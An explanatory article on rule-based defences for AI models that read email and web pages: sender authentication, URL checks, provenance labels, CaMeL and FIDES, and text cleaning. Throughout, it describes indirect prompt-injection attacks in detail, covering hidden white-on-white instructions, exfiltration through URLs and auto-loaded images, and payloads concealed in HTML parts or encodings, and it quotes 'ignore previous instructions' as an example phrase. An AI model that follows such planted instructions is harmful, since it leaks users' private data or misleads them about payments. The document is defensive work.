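# Rule-based checks on what language models read and write: language identification, URL and domain inspection, and provenance

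## What conventional checks are and what they guard against

Conventional checks are tests that software applies to the material a language model reads and to the links and requests the model produces. They use fixed rules, lists or simple statistics, without relying on a language model's judgement. Mail servers verified senders, browsers warned of known phishing sites and search engines inferred the language of web pages long before today's language models existed, and most of the other checks are also older than these models. The checks gained a new use when companies connected chatbots to inboxes, because a model that reads a stranger's email may also follow instructions in it.

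A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An assistant combines such a model with ordinary software that gathers text for the model and acts on its output. The model can write a tool call, which names a function, such as "open page" or "send email", and gives its inputs. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model. An agent is an assistant that works through several such steps by itself.

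### An invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant with access to her inbox to summarise an email from a supplier. The email links to the October invoice, and the assistant opens the link to find the amount due. The page would look like any other invoice to the office manager, but the model also receives a sentence written in white type on a white background. The sentence is an instruction for any AI system to collect recent messages from the inbox and send them to an outside address.

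In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in an email, page or file, and a language model that reads it may follow them as if the user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and described attacks in which a personal assistant reads a hostile email, looks up personal data and emails it out.

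Attackers have since tried versions of this on real targets. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports a case from the email security company Barracuda that resembles the supplier's invoice example. A hidden block in an invoice email told the summarising AI to add a fake priority action that changed a vendor's payment details, so that an employee might wire money to the attacker. On the web, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs and two other sources and confirmed about 15,400 injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and response headers. The most common way to hide injections in displayable text was low contrast between the text and its background.

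### Why a model confuses instructions with data

Before the model writes a summary, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the office manager's request, the supplier's email and, after the tool call, the invoice page. Markers called role tags show where each piece begins and who supplied it. The model receives all of this text, including the tags, as one sequence of tokens.

Older software separates instructions from data more firmly than language models do. A database can accept a customer's name through a parameterised query, which makes the engine treat the name as a value and never as a command, whatever characters it contains. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent, because a model only ever predicts the next token. He concludes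 that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can database injection.

A model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client and told the model to summarise messages but not act on requests inside them. One message, a friendly note about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends email.

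To measure the problem, Zverev and colleagues built 9,160 test items, each with a task, some data and a small unrelated request as a probe. In one item, the task is to classify the mood of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the output contains the word "murder", the model answered the probe. The separation score is the share of probes that a model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data, counting only those it answers when they appear in its instructions. A perfect model would score 100%. All the models tested fell well short, and neither careful prompting nor further training fixed the problem without making the models less useful. Those models are now old, but *ASIDE* (2025), which tries to build the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture, uses the same test items.

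*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible reason for the failure. The researchers trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations to detect which role the model assigns to each token. Style affected the results more than the tags did. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was wrapped in tags for user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. On this account, the white sentence on the invoice page is more likely to work the more it sounds like the office manager.

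How often attacks succeed depends on the set-up. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which have since had successors. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as the frequency to expect in ordinary use. The average was higher in *INFUSE* (2026), a more recent benchmark, where a language model acting as judge classified the agent as compromised in 19.6% of attack runs and a simpler automatic rule did so in 15.4%. By the judge's count, GPT-5 failed in 26.3% of runs, the later GPT-5.4 in 12.6% and the small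 GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%, so a developer cannot assume that a more capable model will also be safer when it reads email.

### Keeping hostile content out and keeping private data in

The attack on the office manager works only if the hidden sentence reaches the model and the inbox data has a way to leave. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these the source, a way to influence the system, and the sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Defenders can check incoming material to keep hostile content out, and check outgoing requests to keep private data in even if the model has accepted a hostile instruction.

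Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it, and a URL is enough to do it. A URL, or web address, names a host (the server to contact) and usually continues with a path and a query, which can hold almost any text. Whoever runs the host can record the full path and query of each request. An attacker can therefore use the hidden sentence to instruct the model to open a page on the attacker's server with text from the inbox added to the end of the address. Even if the server returns a blank page or an error, the text will be in its log. Images can leak data with even less for the user to notice. If the assistant's answer contains an image address with data in it, and the chat window loads images automatically, displaying the answer sends the data. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), the company's Gemini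 assistant does not render external images, which prevents leaks through automatically loaded images.

Many checks on what a model reads or writes use a blocklist, which stops only the listed items, or an allowlist, which lets only the listed items through. The table shows the main conventional checks, the harm each one addresses, and the harm it misses.

| Check | Harm it addresses | Harm that gets past it |
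|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | A stranger's email that uses the supplier's domain without permission | Hostile text from the supplier's real account after a break-in; anything on the linked page |
| Text cleaning | Instructions in comments, invisible type or zero-width characters | Instructions in ordinary, visible prose |
| Language label | Text in a language that later filters handle badly | Hostile text in a language that the filters handle well |
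| URL parsing | Links whose spelling or visible text disguises the real host | A plainly written link to a hostile page |
| Domain reputation | Pages on domains with a record of abuse | New domains; hostile text on a respected site |
| Outgoing restrictions | Requests to hosts that the operator has not approved | Data sent through an approved host; a false statement in the summary |
| Exact-URL provenance (proof that the complete URL existed in a source that could not have inserted the user's data) | An address that the model composed with private data in it | Data that leaves by email or another tool; hostile text on a page with a known address |

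Barracuda's main sample illustrates the gap in the reputation row. The message came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, and Mascellino reports that both helped it pass reputation-based filters. Barracuda did not disclose how widespread the campaign was.

Outgoing checks also miss some attacks, because an injection can do damage without sending anything out. If it makes the summary show the wrong bank account, the office manager makes the payment herself. How much to rely on incoming or outgoing checks therefore depends on which attacks a system faces, and the evidence on that is mixed. Khodayari and colleagues counted only 13 attempts at data theft among their 15,387 confirmed injections. Far more tried to make the model produce garbage, promote a product or leave the site's content alone. But OpenAI describes the typical attack on ChatGPT as an attempt to move secret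 information from a conversation to a third party. These findings are compatible because a scan of public pages mostly finds site owners addressing any crawler that visits, whereas someone who attacks a particular assistant knows it has access to private data.

### Which tests count as conventional

Companies that run assistants combine several kinds of defence. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) divides the defences of Google's office suite into deterministic defences, machine-learning models, and defences built on large language models. The deterministic defences are user confirmation, URL cleaning, rules about which tools may follow one another, and quick fixes that match a set text pattern. Engineers can change these with a configuration update, which is faster than retraining a model.

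Most conventional checks would fall into that deterministic group, but language identification does not fit neatly because some language identifiers are small neural networks trained on examples. In practice, these still behave much more like a lookup than like a chatbot. They need little compute, a given version returns the same label and score for the same text, and an engineer can measure their errors on samples whose language is known. An attacker may be able to cause a wrong label, but no text in an email can make the identifier do anything other than label. It is therefore more useful to separate fixed, inspectable tests that need little compute from the judgement of a large model than to classify software by whether it uses machine learning.

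Guard models, which are separate machine-learning models that judge whether an input, output or action is safe, are mostly not conventional checks. In the benchmark of *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), guards judged 1,220 tool calls from simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, of which 352 were unsafe. Most of the guards assessed whether the user's request was malicious, whether a third party was attacking and whether the action was harmful, and blocked the step if the combined score reached 0.5. Such a guard can assess things that no fixed rule captures, such as whether forwarding ten messages makes sense for someone who asked for a summary. It also shares the weaknesses of other models that read language. When the researchers translated only the user's request, the guards' error rates changed. OpenAI says that fully developed attacks, which read like ordinary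 social engineering, usually get past classifiers that screen incoming text.

Fixed rules do no better when they try to judge language. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways, and recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. An allowlist of hosts is one such safeguard. It checks which server a request would go to, and the wording of a hidden sentence does not change that, however persuasive it is. Conventional checks are more reliable for testing a domain, a host or a complete URL than for deciding what a sentence means.

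### Error rates when attacks are rare

Three numbers describe how well a check performs. Recall is the share of harmful items that it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right. Vendors tend to quote recall, but precision matters more to the person who handles the alarms. Precision depends on how common attacks are as well as on the check.

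Take 100,000 emails, 100 of them malicious, and a check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 90 of the malicious emails and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false alarms. Of 1,089 alarms in total, 90 are right, so the precision is about 8%. In general, if b is the share of items that are harmful (the base rate), then

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)).

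If one email in ten were malicious, the same check would have a precision of about 91%. If one in a thousand were, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct. If the check deleted every email it flagged, this company would lose 999 legitimate emails. Stopping the assistant from opening links in flagged emails, instead of deleting them, would do much less harm at the same error rate.

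Injections on the open web are rarer still. In the part of their data that comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion URLs, about eight in a million. They searched for 3,963 fixed phrases and got 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections, a precision of 43%. They automatically counted every match in a response header as real, which raised the precision; without the headers, it drops to roughly 30%. Many of the false matches were tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection. Most matches from a naive search in Google's own scan of Common Crawl were also harmless, so Google passed the candidates to a language model and then to human reviewers. Recall is unknown for both scans because nobody knows how many injections used other wording.

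High recall also protects less against an attacker who keeps trying. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes on prompt injection, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless, because an attacker needs only one success. If each of 100 attempts had an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one got through. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and learns from each failure, should succeed more often.

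The verdict is too harsh when attackers do not adapt. 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, and a filter that takes little compute could remove many of these copies before the model reads them. But some of that repetition may come from the method, because searching for known phrases mostly finds attacks that resemble them.

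## Checking who sent an email and where a page came from

The sender's address on an email proves little by itself, because the basic email protocol lets a server put any address there. A stranger could send an invoice under a supplier's address. Mail operators have since added four checks, SPF, DKIM, DMARC and ARC, which a receiving server can run before any language model reads the message. They test domains, not people, using records that domain owners publish in a public directory called DNS.

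### How the four email checks work

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the From address. Mail servers also exchange an envelope address, which they use to return undeliverable mail. The two often differ for good reasons, for instance when a company sends its newsletter through an outside service.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether a server is allowed to send mail for the domain in the envelope address. The domain's owner publishes a list of permitted servers in DNS. The receiving server looks up this list and checks whether the connecting server's IP address is on it. SPF does not check the message text or the From address.

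DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) tests a cryptographic signature. The sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and names the signing domain. The receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key, which it fetches from that domain's DNS records. If the signature is valid, a server with access to the private key signed the message, and nobody has changed the signed parts since. Kucherawy (2019) explains in *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* that an SPF pass means the message came by a route the domain's owner approved, while a DKIM signature does not depend on the route and so can survive forwarding.

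An attacker can pass both checks with a domain of his own and still write the supplier's address in the From line. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by comparing domains. If the From domain has a DMARC record, a message passes when

(SPF passes and its domain aligns with the From domain) or (DKIM passes and its domain aligns with the From domain).

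*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) defines two degrees of alignment. Strict alignment requires identical domains. Relaxed alignment, the default, requires only that the domains share an organisational domain, which is normally the registrable domain, so news.supplier.example aligns with supplier.example. The domain owner's DMARC record also contains a policy for mail that fails. "None" means that the owner expresses no preference, "quarantine" that the owner considers such mail suspicious, and "reject" that the owner considers the use of the domain invalid.

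ARC (Authenticated Received Chain) is for forwarded mail. A forwarding server records the message's authentication results on arrival, signs this record and sends it with the message. If several servers forward the message, their records form a chain, and the last server can verify every signature.

According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises email, published a revision of DMARC on 20 May 2026 and moved DMARC onto its standards track. The revision removes a tag for applying a policy to only a sample of messages and adds one for testing a policy. To find the organisational domain, receivers now query DNS at successive levels of the domain name instead of consulting a shared list of public suffixes such as .co.uk. Older software may therefore occasionally reach a different result for the same message.

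The new standard's most important rule for a mail pipeline is that a receiver must not reject a message solely because the sender's domain has a "reject" policy. The receiver must consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns, and if it has none, it must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". Herr and Levine doubt that this rule will change much, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail.

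### A forged invoice and a forwarded one

Suppose an attacker sends the office manager an invoice with accounts@supplier.example in the From line, but uses his own domain, attacker.example, for the envelope address and the DKIM signature. The real supplier also sends an invoice, to a trade association's mailing list. The association's server adds a footer and relays the message to the office manager without changing the From or envelope address.

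| Check | Forged invoice | Forwarded invoice |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Pass, for attacker.example | Fail: the association's server is not on the supplier's list |
| DKIM | Pass, for attacker.example | Fail: the footer changed the signed body |
| DMARC | Fail: attacker.example does not align with supplier.example | Fail: neither SPF nor DKIM validated a domain |
| ARC | No chain, or one that the attacker signed | Valid chain, with a record that the message passed on arrival |

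The forgery passes two checks that the genuine invoice fails, so a pipeline that looked only at SPF and DKIM would rate the forgery as more trustworthy. DMARC stops the forgery, but the forwarded invoice fails DMARC too. If the association had forwarded the invoice without adding a footer, the supplier's DKIM signature would normally have remained valid and the invoice would have passed DMARC. Herr and Levine therefore require domains with a "reject" policy to sign their mail with DKIM and not rely on SPF alone.

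ARC could separate the two messages, but only if the office's mail server already trusts the association, because an attacker can also sign a chain that contains a false result. Adams and Levine (2026) report in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* that receivers never built a reputation system for the many servers that forward mail. Early adopters kept allowlists of known forwarders, which did not scale to the open internet. The working-group draft, dated April 2026, recommends that operators stop relying on ARC between organisations and that its useful parts go into DKIM2, a successor to DKIM still under development.

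Adams and Levine also note that an ARC record identifies who handled a message but not what they changed. This is a particular problem when a language model reads the mail, because a message with a valid chain could contain the supplier's invoice and a paragraph the supplier never wrote, and the model would receive both as one text.

Most mailing lists now avoid the DMARC failure by putting their own address in the From line. The forwarded invoice would then pass DMARC as mail from the association, and the pipeline should record the association as the sender. If the software takes the supplier's name from the text, it wrongly records the pass as the supplier's.

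### Reading the results safely

The company's mail server can run these checks and write the results into a header named Authentication-Results, so the software that feeds the assistant does not have to run them itself. The header starts with an identifier for the server that ran the checks, followed by entries such as "spf=pass" and "dmarc=fail".

Anyone who sends an email can also write such a header, so an attacker could include one that carries the identifier of the office's own server and reports a DMARC pass. Under Kucherawy's specification, the receiving server must delete any incoming header that carries its own identifier before it adds a genuine one. Software that processes the email later should ignore the header unless an administrator has confirmed that the server does this, and should then accept only the configured identifier. It should also ignore headers inside attached emails,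 which usually hold old results from elsewhere.

Ordinary code should read the email headers and pass only the result of its check to the language model. If the model read the raw headers itself, a forged line could mislead it.

The code also has to handle results other than "pass" and "fail". A DMARC result of "none" means that the domain has no DMARC record, and "temperror" means that a temporary problem, such as an unreachable DNS server, interrupted the check. A rule that restricts only messages marked "fail" would treat both as safe. Herr and Levine describe a related trick, in which an attacker puts several domains in the From line. DMARC does not cover such messages, so a careless receiver may display the forged domain without testing it. It is safer to treat every message without a clear pass as unauthenticated.

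### What a pass does not prove

A DMARC pass means that the owner of the From domain authorised its use for that message. An attacker can easily authorise the use of his own domain. Kucherawy gives the example of examp1e.com, with the digit one in place of the letter l. If its owner signs mail properly, a receiving server will correctly report a pass.

DMARC also doesn't check the display name, the free text that many mail programs show in place of the address. A sender could put "Supplier Accounts" in front of any address. A summary that identified the sender by this name would mislead the office manager even though every check had worked. The pipeline can avoid this by adding the authenticated domain to the summary, outside the text the model writes.

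The checks also don't validate the part of the address before the @ sign. At a public email provider, where strangers share one domain, a pass therefore shows only that the provider authorised the message. Herr and Levine show that, under relaxed alignment, someone who controls the DNS records of a company's subdomain, such as a neglected marketing site, can send mail that passes as the main domain. Strict alignment prevents this, but nearly all domain owners use the relaxed form.

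A hijacked account is harder to detect. If an attacker logs in to the supplier's mailbox, the supplier's server sends the message and signs it with the supplier's key. The check results are all accurate, even though the supplier's staff did not write the text.

### Sender history and first-contact flags

A mail system can partly compensate for this weakness by storing the addresses each employee has exchanged mail with and flagging messages from addresses new to the recipient. This catches look-alike domains well, because examp1e.com has no history with the office even if example.com has years of it. The history must use authenticated addresses. If it used display names, or From addresses that failed DMARC, the system would treat a forged message as mail from a known sender. Outside databases provide separate evidence about a domain's age and known abuse.

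An email from a new sender is weak evidence of an attack, because every legitimate customer is also a new sender at first. Suppose that 5% of the 100,000 emails in the earlier calculation come from new senders, including all 100 malicious ones. Flagging new senders would mark 5,000 emails, and only 2% of them would be malicious. As before, blocking links and replies for the flagged emails would do far less harm than deleting them.

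A sender's history misleads in the opposite way when an attacker takes over an old account, because the long record makes the message look safer. More detailed records help a little, because the software can compare a message with earlier mail from the same address and flag a new reply address, a link to a host that the supplier has never used, or an account number that differs from the one on past invoices. These comparisons don't require judging what the text means. An attacker who has read the old correspondence can imitate most of it, but must change the account number to receive the money.

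### What HTTPS establishes about a web page

The assistant usually follows the link in the invoice email over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a host name before issuing a certificate for it. The fetching software verifies the certificate during the connection and can then confirm that it has reached a server for that host and that nobody altered the page on the way.

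An HTTPS certificate is useful mainly because it makes the host name reliable enough for software to look up in an allowlist or a record of past visits. It does not establish who wrote the page or whether the host is honest. The owner of examp1e.com can get a valid certificate, often free and within minutes.

A correctly identified, respectable host can still carry text written by strangers. Shops publish reviews, newspapers publish comments, and document services host files that anyone with an account can write. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker does not need to control the website, since user-generated content or a compromised advertising network may be enough. The paper's attack pages carried instructions in several places, including titles and descriptions. Many assistants load titles and descriptions automatically to preview a link, so the instructions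 can steer the model without the user seeing them.

The software should therefore record a more specific origin than the host whenever it can find one. A document service's API may show which account owns a file and who wrote each comment. The pipeline can then record a colleague's document and a stranger's comment on it as separate origins, even though both come from the same host. A page downloaded as plain HTML rarely shows so clearly who wrote each part. If the software cannot tell the parts apart, it should treat the whole page as the work of its least trusted contributor.

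### Content credentials for images and other media

Models can also read text in images, such as a picture of an invoice, so it matters where an image came from too. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for recording the origin of media files. The records, called Content Credentials, contain statements about the file, such as which camera or program produced it and how it was later edited. The program that creates the record includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a certificate.

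To validate the file, software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and checks that the signer's certificate comes from a trusted issuer. If someone alters the picture without making a new record, the hash no longer matches. A program that supports the standard can add a new signed record that refers to the previous one, so a photograph keeps its history through several edits.

The credentials are usually stored as metadata inside the file, and this metadata is easily lost. Many websites and messaging apps discard it when they compress an upload, a screenshot does not copy it, and anyone who wants to hide a file's history can delete it. A file that has lost its credentials looks like the great majority of files, which never had any, so missing credentials are not evidence of forgery. The standard lets a publisher link the file to a stored copy of the credentials through an invisible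 watermark or a fingerprint of the visible content, but this helps only if the publisher prepared for it and the checking software searches for the copy.

Valid credentials do not make the contents safe for a model to obey. An attacker who can obtain a certificate can sign his own picture with instructions written across it. The validator should report who signed the file and whether the signature is valid, but it should not pass the record's free text to the model.

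### Letting an origin label limit later actions

These checks show where each item came from, but that information is of little use if it is lost once the model has read the text. Information-flow control, a field of computer security that dates from the 1970s, prevents this. Software outside the model labels each item, copies the labels to anything computed from it, and checks them before running a tool. Microsoft describes the result as a deterministic security system, which makes it the same kind of control as an allowlist of hosts.

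The labels usually cover two properties. Integrity concerns who could have influenced the text, and confidentiality concerns who may read it. Combined data takes the more restrictive label in both respects:

integrity(a and b) = trusted only if a and b are both trusted

readers(a and b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Suppose the office manager and the supplier may read an invoice, and the office manager and her director may read a budget. A summary of both documents may go only to the office manager, the only person who may read both. If the invoice is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

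The labels can apply to single fields of an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a system could trust a sender's address if DMARC has authenticated it. The assistant should still treat the body of even a supplier's authenticated email as data it may report on, not as instructions, because the supplier's account may have been hijacked.

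### CaMeL and FIDES

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model plans and uses tools while a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short Python program from the user's request before anything from the inbox can influence it, so a sentence hidden in an email cannot add a step to the program. If the user asks to send the invoice total to the director, the program would fetch the email, have the quarantined model extract the amount, and send the result.

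An attacker might still corrupt the values the program handles. If the office manager asks the assistant to forward a file to the person named in the invoice, the attacker can supply his own address as that person's. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL counters this by recording the sources and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary Python code checks the values and returns "allow" or "deny". The attacker is not among the file's permitted readers, so a suitable policy blocks the email even though the plan is what the user asked for.

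FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the software stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model extract information from it. If the plan depends on the text itself, the planning model can open the variable, but from then on the whole conversation is untrusted and the policies block consequential actions.

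Some tasks depend on a small part of the hidden text. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an assistant reads three emails and creates a calendar entry if one of them asks for a meeting. The quarantined model only has to answer yes or no to whether one does. An attacker may still influence the answer, but one bit is unlikely to carry an instruction, so a less strict policy can let the planner act on it. Costa and colleagues left this restricted output out of the version they tested because few of the test tasks needed it.

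### What the protection costs

Both systems' published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack account. Costa and colleagues used a version with 97 user tasks, 36 injection tasks, and functions that automatically check whether the user or the attacker succeeded. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment. They assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

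The table gives their results with GPT-4o. Injection counts exclude cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the completion rates come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
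| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The perfect security results come from the policies rather than the hidden variables, since even the ordinary agent let no injection through once its tool calls had to satisfy the policies. Hiding the text recovers some of the lost usefulness. On a simple average of the four environments, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them, while FIDES with policies completed 50%. With o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer of the errors Costa and colleagues saw, such as mixing up variable names.

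A better model cannot recover all of the loss. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid. About 43% of the banking and Slack tasks require the planner to see some data before choosing its next step, compared with 5% of the office tasks. An assistant that mostly summarises and files email should therefore lose less than one that acts on the contents of messages.

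The zeros in the table also depend on favourable labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This tests the enforcement cleanly, but a company has to choose its labels without knowing where attackers will write. The count also leaves out attacks that only change text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking data, such as one that puts a false bank account in the office manager's summary. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulated quarantined model can still return wrong results.

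Published summaries of CaMeL's results are similarly positive. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it performs much better than simpler defences, such as filtering the list of tools, with a modest loss of usefulness, and predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL will probably have the same difficulty with tasks in which an email determines the next step, because its planner writes the program before the email has been read.

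Software companies have begun to adopt the approach. In May, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to CaMeL so that software can check a plan before it runs as well as at each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the protection to several agents that work together. It describes an attack in which the planning model of an email agent reads an injected instruction directly, changes its plan and leaks private data. The separation between planning and reading fails in that case, so messages between agents need origin labels, as outside emails do.

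## Cleaning pages and emails so that checks see what the model sees

The office manager, a spam filter and the assistant's language model can each receive a different text from the same email. The office manager sees the message as her mail program displays it. The filter may scan only a plain-text version, while the model may receive the underlying HTML, the code that describes a formatted page, including comments and invisible sentences. If the two differ, the filter's approval doesn't cover what the model reads. Cleaning reduces the email or page to a single text, which all later checks and the model then use.

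### How one file yields several texts

Email programs usually include both a plain-text and an HTML version of a formatted message. The email format, MIME, packages the two as alternatives, and the recipient's program displays the richest one it supports. The two versions should match, but no software enforces this. An attacker can put an ordinary invoice in the plain-text part and add a hidden instruction to the HTML part, where a filter that reads only plain text will not find it. The pipeline should choose one part, normally the HTML because the office manager sees it, and discard the other. It can also record a large difference between the two, although this is weak evidence of an attack because the plain-text part of many newsletters is just a link to the web version.

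Mail programs also encode text for transport. The quoted-printable encoding turns "café" into `caf=C3=A9`, and base64 turns a whole message into a string of letters and digits that no phrase search would match. HTML also has its own codes, so a browser displays both `&#105;nvoice` and `in<b></b>voice` as "invoice".

Scripts can add or replace text after a web page loads, so a program that downloads only the HTML may miss text that a browser would display. A server can also send different pages to different visitors. The software should therefore fetch the page once and give the same copy to the checks and the model.

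### Titles, comments and preview fields

An HTML page contains a lot of text outside its visible body. It has a title for the browser tab, a description for search engines, and often a separate title and description for link previews in chat programs. Developers also leave code comments, which browsers ignore.

Lan and colleagues tested how often an attack succeeds from several of these places. They gave secret data to an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and asked it to summarise a page that contained an instruction to send the data to an outside server. The software passed up to 500 characters of each field to the model without stripping HTML. In the simplest setting, with 30 runs per field, the agent contacted the server every time when the instruction was in the title, the body or the text of a link, and 29 times when it was in the description. It never contacted the server in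 120 runs with harmless pages.

The test favoured the attacker, since the model had only minimal standing instructions and the secret was already in its context. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current commercial assistant would perform. But they were similar across fields, so a developer who drops the description and keeps the title gains almost nothing. It is better to keep only the fields the task needs. A summary, for example, needs the body and perhaps the title, but not the comments. Even then, the attacker can use the body, which worked as well as any other field in this test.

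### The order of the steps

A cleaning program can work in this order:

1. Undo the transport encoding and convert the bytes to Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Where bytes make no sense in the declared character set, insert Unicode's replacement character, U+FFFD, so that the damage stays visible.
2. Parse the HTML with a parser that follows the same rules as browsers. Simple pattern matching fails on malformed tags, which browsers repair.
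3. Keep the fields that the task needs and label each one.
4. Remove or mark text that a reader would not see.
5. Remove or mark invisible characters, then normalise the text, so that equivalent spellings become identical.
6. Store the result and give it to every later check and to the model.

The order of the steps matters because one step can produce something that the next has to handle. The HTML code `&#8203;`, for example, becomes an invisible character only when the parser decodes it, so a character filter that ran before the parser would miss it. Each decoding step should run only once. A programming tutorial might contain `&amp;#8203;` to display the code itself, and decoding it twice would turn it into an invisible character.

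Normalisation comes late for a similar reason. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) points out that joining two normalised texts can produce one that is not normalised, for instance when the first ends in a letter and the second begins with an accent that belongs on it. Deleting an invisible character between a letter and an accent has the same effect.

### Text hidden by colour, size or position

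An attacker can hide a sentence by giving it the colour of its background or a font size of zero, by placing it beyond the edge of the screen, or by covering it with a picture. Rules for size are simple. Colour needs a threshold, because text in almost-white on white is as invisible as pure white. A common measure, from accessibility guidelines for the web, is

contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05),

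where L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white has a contrast of 21, and two identical colours have a contrast of 1. Pale grey small print may have only about 1.6. A cut-off at 1.2 would keep that small print and remove almost-white text, but an attacker who knows the cut-off can choose a colour just above it.

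The program also has to work out which colours the reader would see. In emails, the colour is often specified next to the text, which makes the check easy. On a web page, the colour may come from a separate style sheet and the background from a picture. The most reliable method is to load the page in a browser that runs without a window and read the final colour, size and position of each element. This is slower, and the browser needs to be isolated from the company's other systems because it runs the page's scripts.

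Much hidden text is harmless. Newsletters often begin with an invisible line that the inbox displays next to the subject, and web pages contain closed menus and labels for screen readers. Removing all of this takes little away from a summary, but treating each instance as an attack would produce far more false alarms than real finds.

Sometimes a person can read part of an email that the model doesn't receive. If the supplier sends the amount due as a picture, the office manager can read it, but a cleaner that keeps only text will remove it. Software that extracts text from pictures can recover the amount, and its output should go through the same checks as the rest of the email.

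### Unicode normalisation

Unicode often has more than one way to store the same visible text. The letter é can be a single character or an e followed by a combining accent. The two look identical, but a simple search for one will not find the other. Normalisation converts them to a common form, and two of the four standard forms matter most here:

NFC = canonical decomposition, then canonical composition

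NFKC = compatibility decomposition, then canonical composition

Canonical decomposition splits é into a letter and an accent, and composition joins them again, so every é ends up as the same single character. Compatibility decomposition also replaces characters that differ in appearance but have related meanings. For example, it turns the full-width letters common in East Asian typography into ordinary ones, which would expose a phrase that an attacker had written in full-width letters to get past a filter.

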